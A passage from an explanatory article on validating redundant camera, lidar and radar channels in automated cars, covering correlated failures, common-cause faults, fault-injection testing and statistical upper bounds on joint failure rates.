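| 0.25 | about 11 million |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

Forty hours is implausibly little for a car. The figure is so low because the model counts a joint error only when two sensors err in the same measurement cycle, which lasts a twentieth of a second. For independent sensors, the choice of interval greatly affects the result. Gottschalk and colleagues count two failures as joint if they fall within the same kilometre. If they had used 10 metres instead, their figure would have fallen from 52 million frames to 5 million, with no change to the car. Real errors often last for many cycles because their causes, such as low sun or a gust of rain, last longer than a twentieth of a second.

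Mobileye says that validating separate channels takes only tens of thousands of hours of data, while validating early fusion takes hundreds of millions of hours after every software update. The claim relies on multiplying the channels' failure rates. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, independently of each other, they fail together once in 100 million hours. Weast uses these figures to meet a goal of one failure in 10 million hours. With an error correlation of 0.01, the same channels would fail together about once in a million hours, missing the goal by a factor of ten. Neither source gives a measured joint failure rate.

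### Why low correlation is so hard to prove

Gottschalk and colleagues found that showing from measurements that the correlation between sensor failures is small enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

Let t be the failure rate that the whole system may have. Two independent channels may then each fail at a rate of √t. For the joint failure rate to stay near t, the correlation must be no larger than about √t as well. Suppose the true correlation is exactly zero, which is the best case. An estimate from N inputs still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the correlation is below about 1.64/√N. They need

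1.64/√N ≤ √t, which means N ≥ 2.7/t

Testing the whole system directly requires N ≥ 3/t. For the German figures, that is 15 billion kilometres, compared with 13.5 billion to prove the correlation.

A system that works as long as either channel works fails exactly when both fail. Its failure rate is the channels' joint failure rate, so measuring one to the required precision means measuring the other.

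Short tests can't distinguish a safe pair of subsystems from a dangerous one. Suppose two subsystems each miss once in 100,000 hours on average, and engineers test both for 100,000 hours. They should expect 0.00001 joint misses if c = 1 and 0.01 if c = 1,000, so in both cases the test will almost certainly end without a joint miss. The test is even slightly too short to establish the reliability of one subsystem, because a subsystem with this miss rate has about a 37% chance of completing it without a miss.

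Berk and colleagues had already suspected that the work saved by testing sensors individually would be needed to prove low correlation between them. Separate testing can still be worthwhile, but its conclusion then depends on an engineering argument that lists the possible common causes of failure and shows that none is likely to make both channels fail.

### Faults that reach several sensors

Possenti and colleagues provide such a list. They sort faults in cameras, lidar and radar by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Every hardware fault on their list, such as a cracked lens or an ageing laser, belongs to one type of sensor. The faults that can occur in all three come from the other groups:

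- Rain, snow, dust and smoke reach all the sensors on a car at once. So can dirt, ice and condensation on their covers.
- Vibration can shift sensors relative to one another. A sensor that has turned by one degree places an object 50 metres away almost 90 centimetres to the side, which may put a pedestrian on the pavement instead of the road. Slow drift is especially hard to notice because the car keeps working.
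- Wrong timestamps make old data look current. At 50 km/h, a car moves 11 metres during a delay of 0.8 seconds.
- A driver program (the software that passes on a sensor's data) can crash, or packets of data can get lost. A camera that keeps sending its last good frame may look perfectly healthy.

The same type of fault can appear in all three sensors without affecting them at the same time. A crash in the camera's driver program needn't affect the radar unless both depend on the same computer. Rain can affect all three at once even if they share no electronics. An engineer therefore has to trace connections that a list of sensor faults doesn't contain, such as a common clock, power supply or mounting bracket. If a bracket holding a camera and a lidar bends, both will misplace a pedestrian in the same direction, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

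Faults can also combine. A small crack in a lens may let in moisture that condenses, and a worn lidar scanner may produce shifting blind spots in fog. Possenti and colleagues derived these combinations from the single faults, so the combinations are cases to test rather than recorded failures on the road. They found that earlier work had paid little attention to combined faults. One testing framework injects several faults caused by the same weather, and one benchmark adds noise to camera and lidar data at the same time.

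They also released a fault-injection toolkit, which adds faults to recorded sensor data. It has 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each graded fault has four levels of severity, and the toolkit labels every altered frame. A tester can use it to produce in an afternoon faults that might take years to encounter on the road.

Testing joint failures takes extra work, though, because the toolkit handles the three data streams separately and gives each frame at most one fault. To simulate a rainstorm, a tester has to schedule rain in all three streams for the same seconds, allowing for different frame rates (in the example dataset, ten per second for the camera and lidar and four for the radar). The severity levels are also uncalibrated, so "severe" rain for the camera and "severe" rain for the lidar may not describe the same storm. If the lidar's rain is too mild, the test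 will make the sensors look more independent than they are. The developers illustrate the faults on single frames and do not measure how well any detector performs under them.

### Recording and reporting joint failures

The law may not require this evidence. Gottschalk and colleagues noted that German legislation on automated driving trials refers to a car's sensing equipment but sets no minimum performance for the AI that interprets the data. Testers can still collect much better evidence than separate failure rates.

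The basic step is to save each channel's output before the system combines them, and to record each channel's misses and false detections for every input. Without this record, nobody can tell whether one channel or both supported a correct decision. Comparing the channels automatically reveals only errors on which they disagree. It can flag a frame for inspection when the camera reports a pedestrian and the radar does not, but if both miss the pedestrian, their outputs look the same as they would for an empty road. Finding joint misses therefore requires labels from people or from a better reference system, including on frames where the channels agree.

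The tester should also keep separate counts for each condition, such as dense fog, night or heavy occlusion, and for easy and hard inputs within each condition. The tester can then test rare conditions more often than they occur. Suppose again that dense fog fills one hour in a thousand. If 10,000 hours of testing in fog produce no joint miss, the rate in fog is below 3 per 10,000 hours with 95% confidence, and fog adds less than 3 × 10⁻⁷ joint misses per hour of ordinary driving. Ordinary driving would take 10 million hours to include that much fog.

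This shortcut works only for conditions the tester has thought of. The other 999 hours need their own bound, and picking out the dangerous-looking scenes can't shorten them much. Gottschalk and colleagues keep frames that look harmless because some fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems began in situations a person would have considered safe.

Testers can inject faults to find which common causes make several channels fail, provided that they apply the same cause to all of them. These tests do not measure how often the cause occurs. If a simulated storm blinds both channels every time, that is a reason to change the design or keep the car off the road in storms, but how much storms add to the failure rate depends on how often they occur.

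Finally, the report should give an upper bound on the rate of joint failures, even if the test found none. With 95% confidence, the rate is below 3/N after no joint failures in N independent trials, 4.7/N after one and 6.3/N after two. Zero joint failures in 100,000 hours therefore gives a bound of 3 per 100,000 hours, which is far higher than one per billion hours. N should count separate occasions, because a thousand frames from the same fog bank are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Berk and colleagues add that testers must fix the length of the test in advance, because stopping when the results look good biases them.

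A bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Berk and colleagues divide the test hours to match the local weather, for example 65% sun, 15% rain, 15% cloud and 5% snow. Suppose two channels fail together 100 times per million hours in snow and once per million hours in other weather. With 5% snow, the overall rate is about 6 per million hours. In a region with 20% snow, the rate for the same car is about 21 per million hours.
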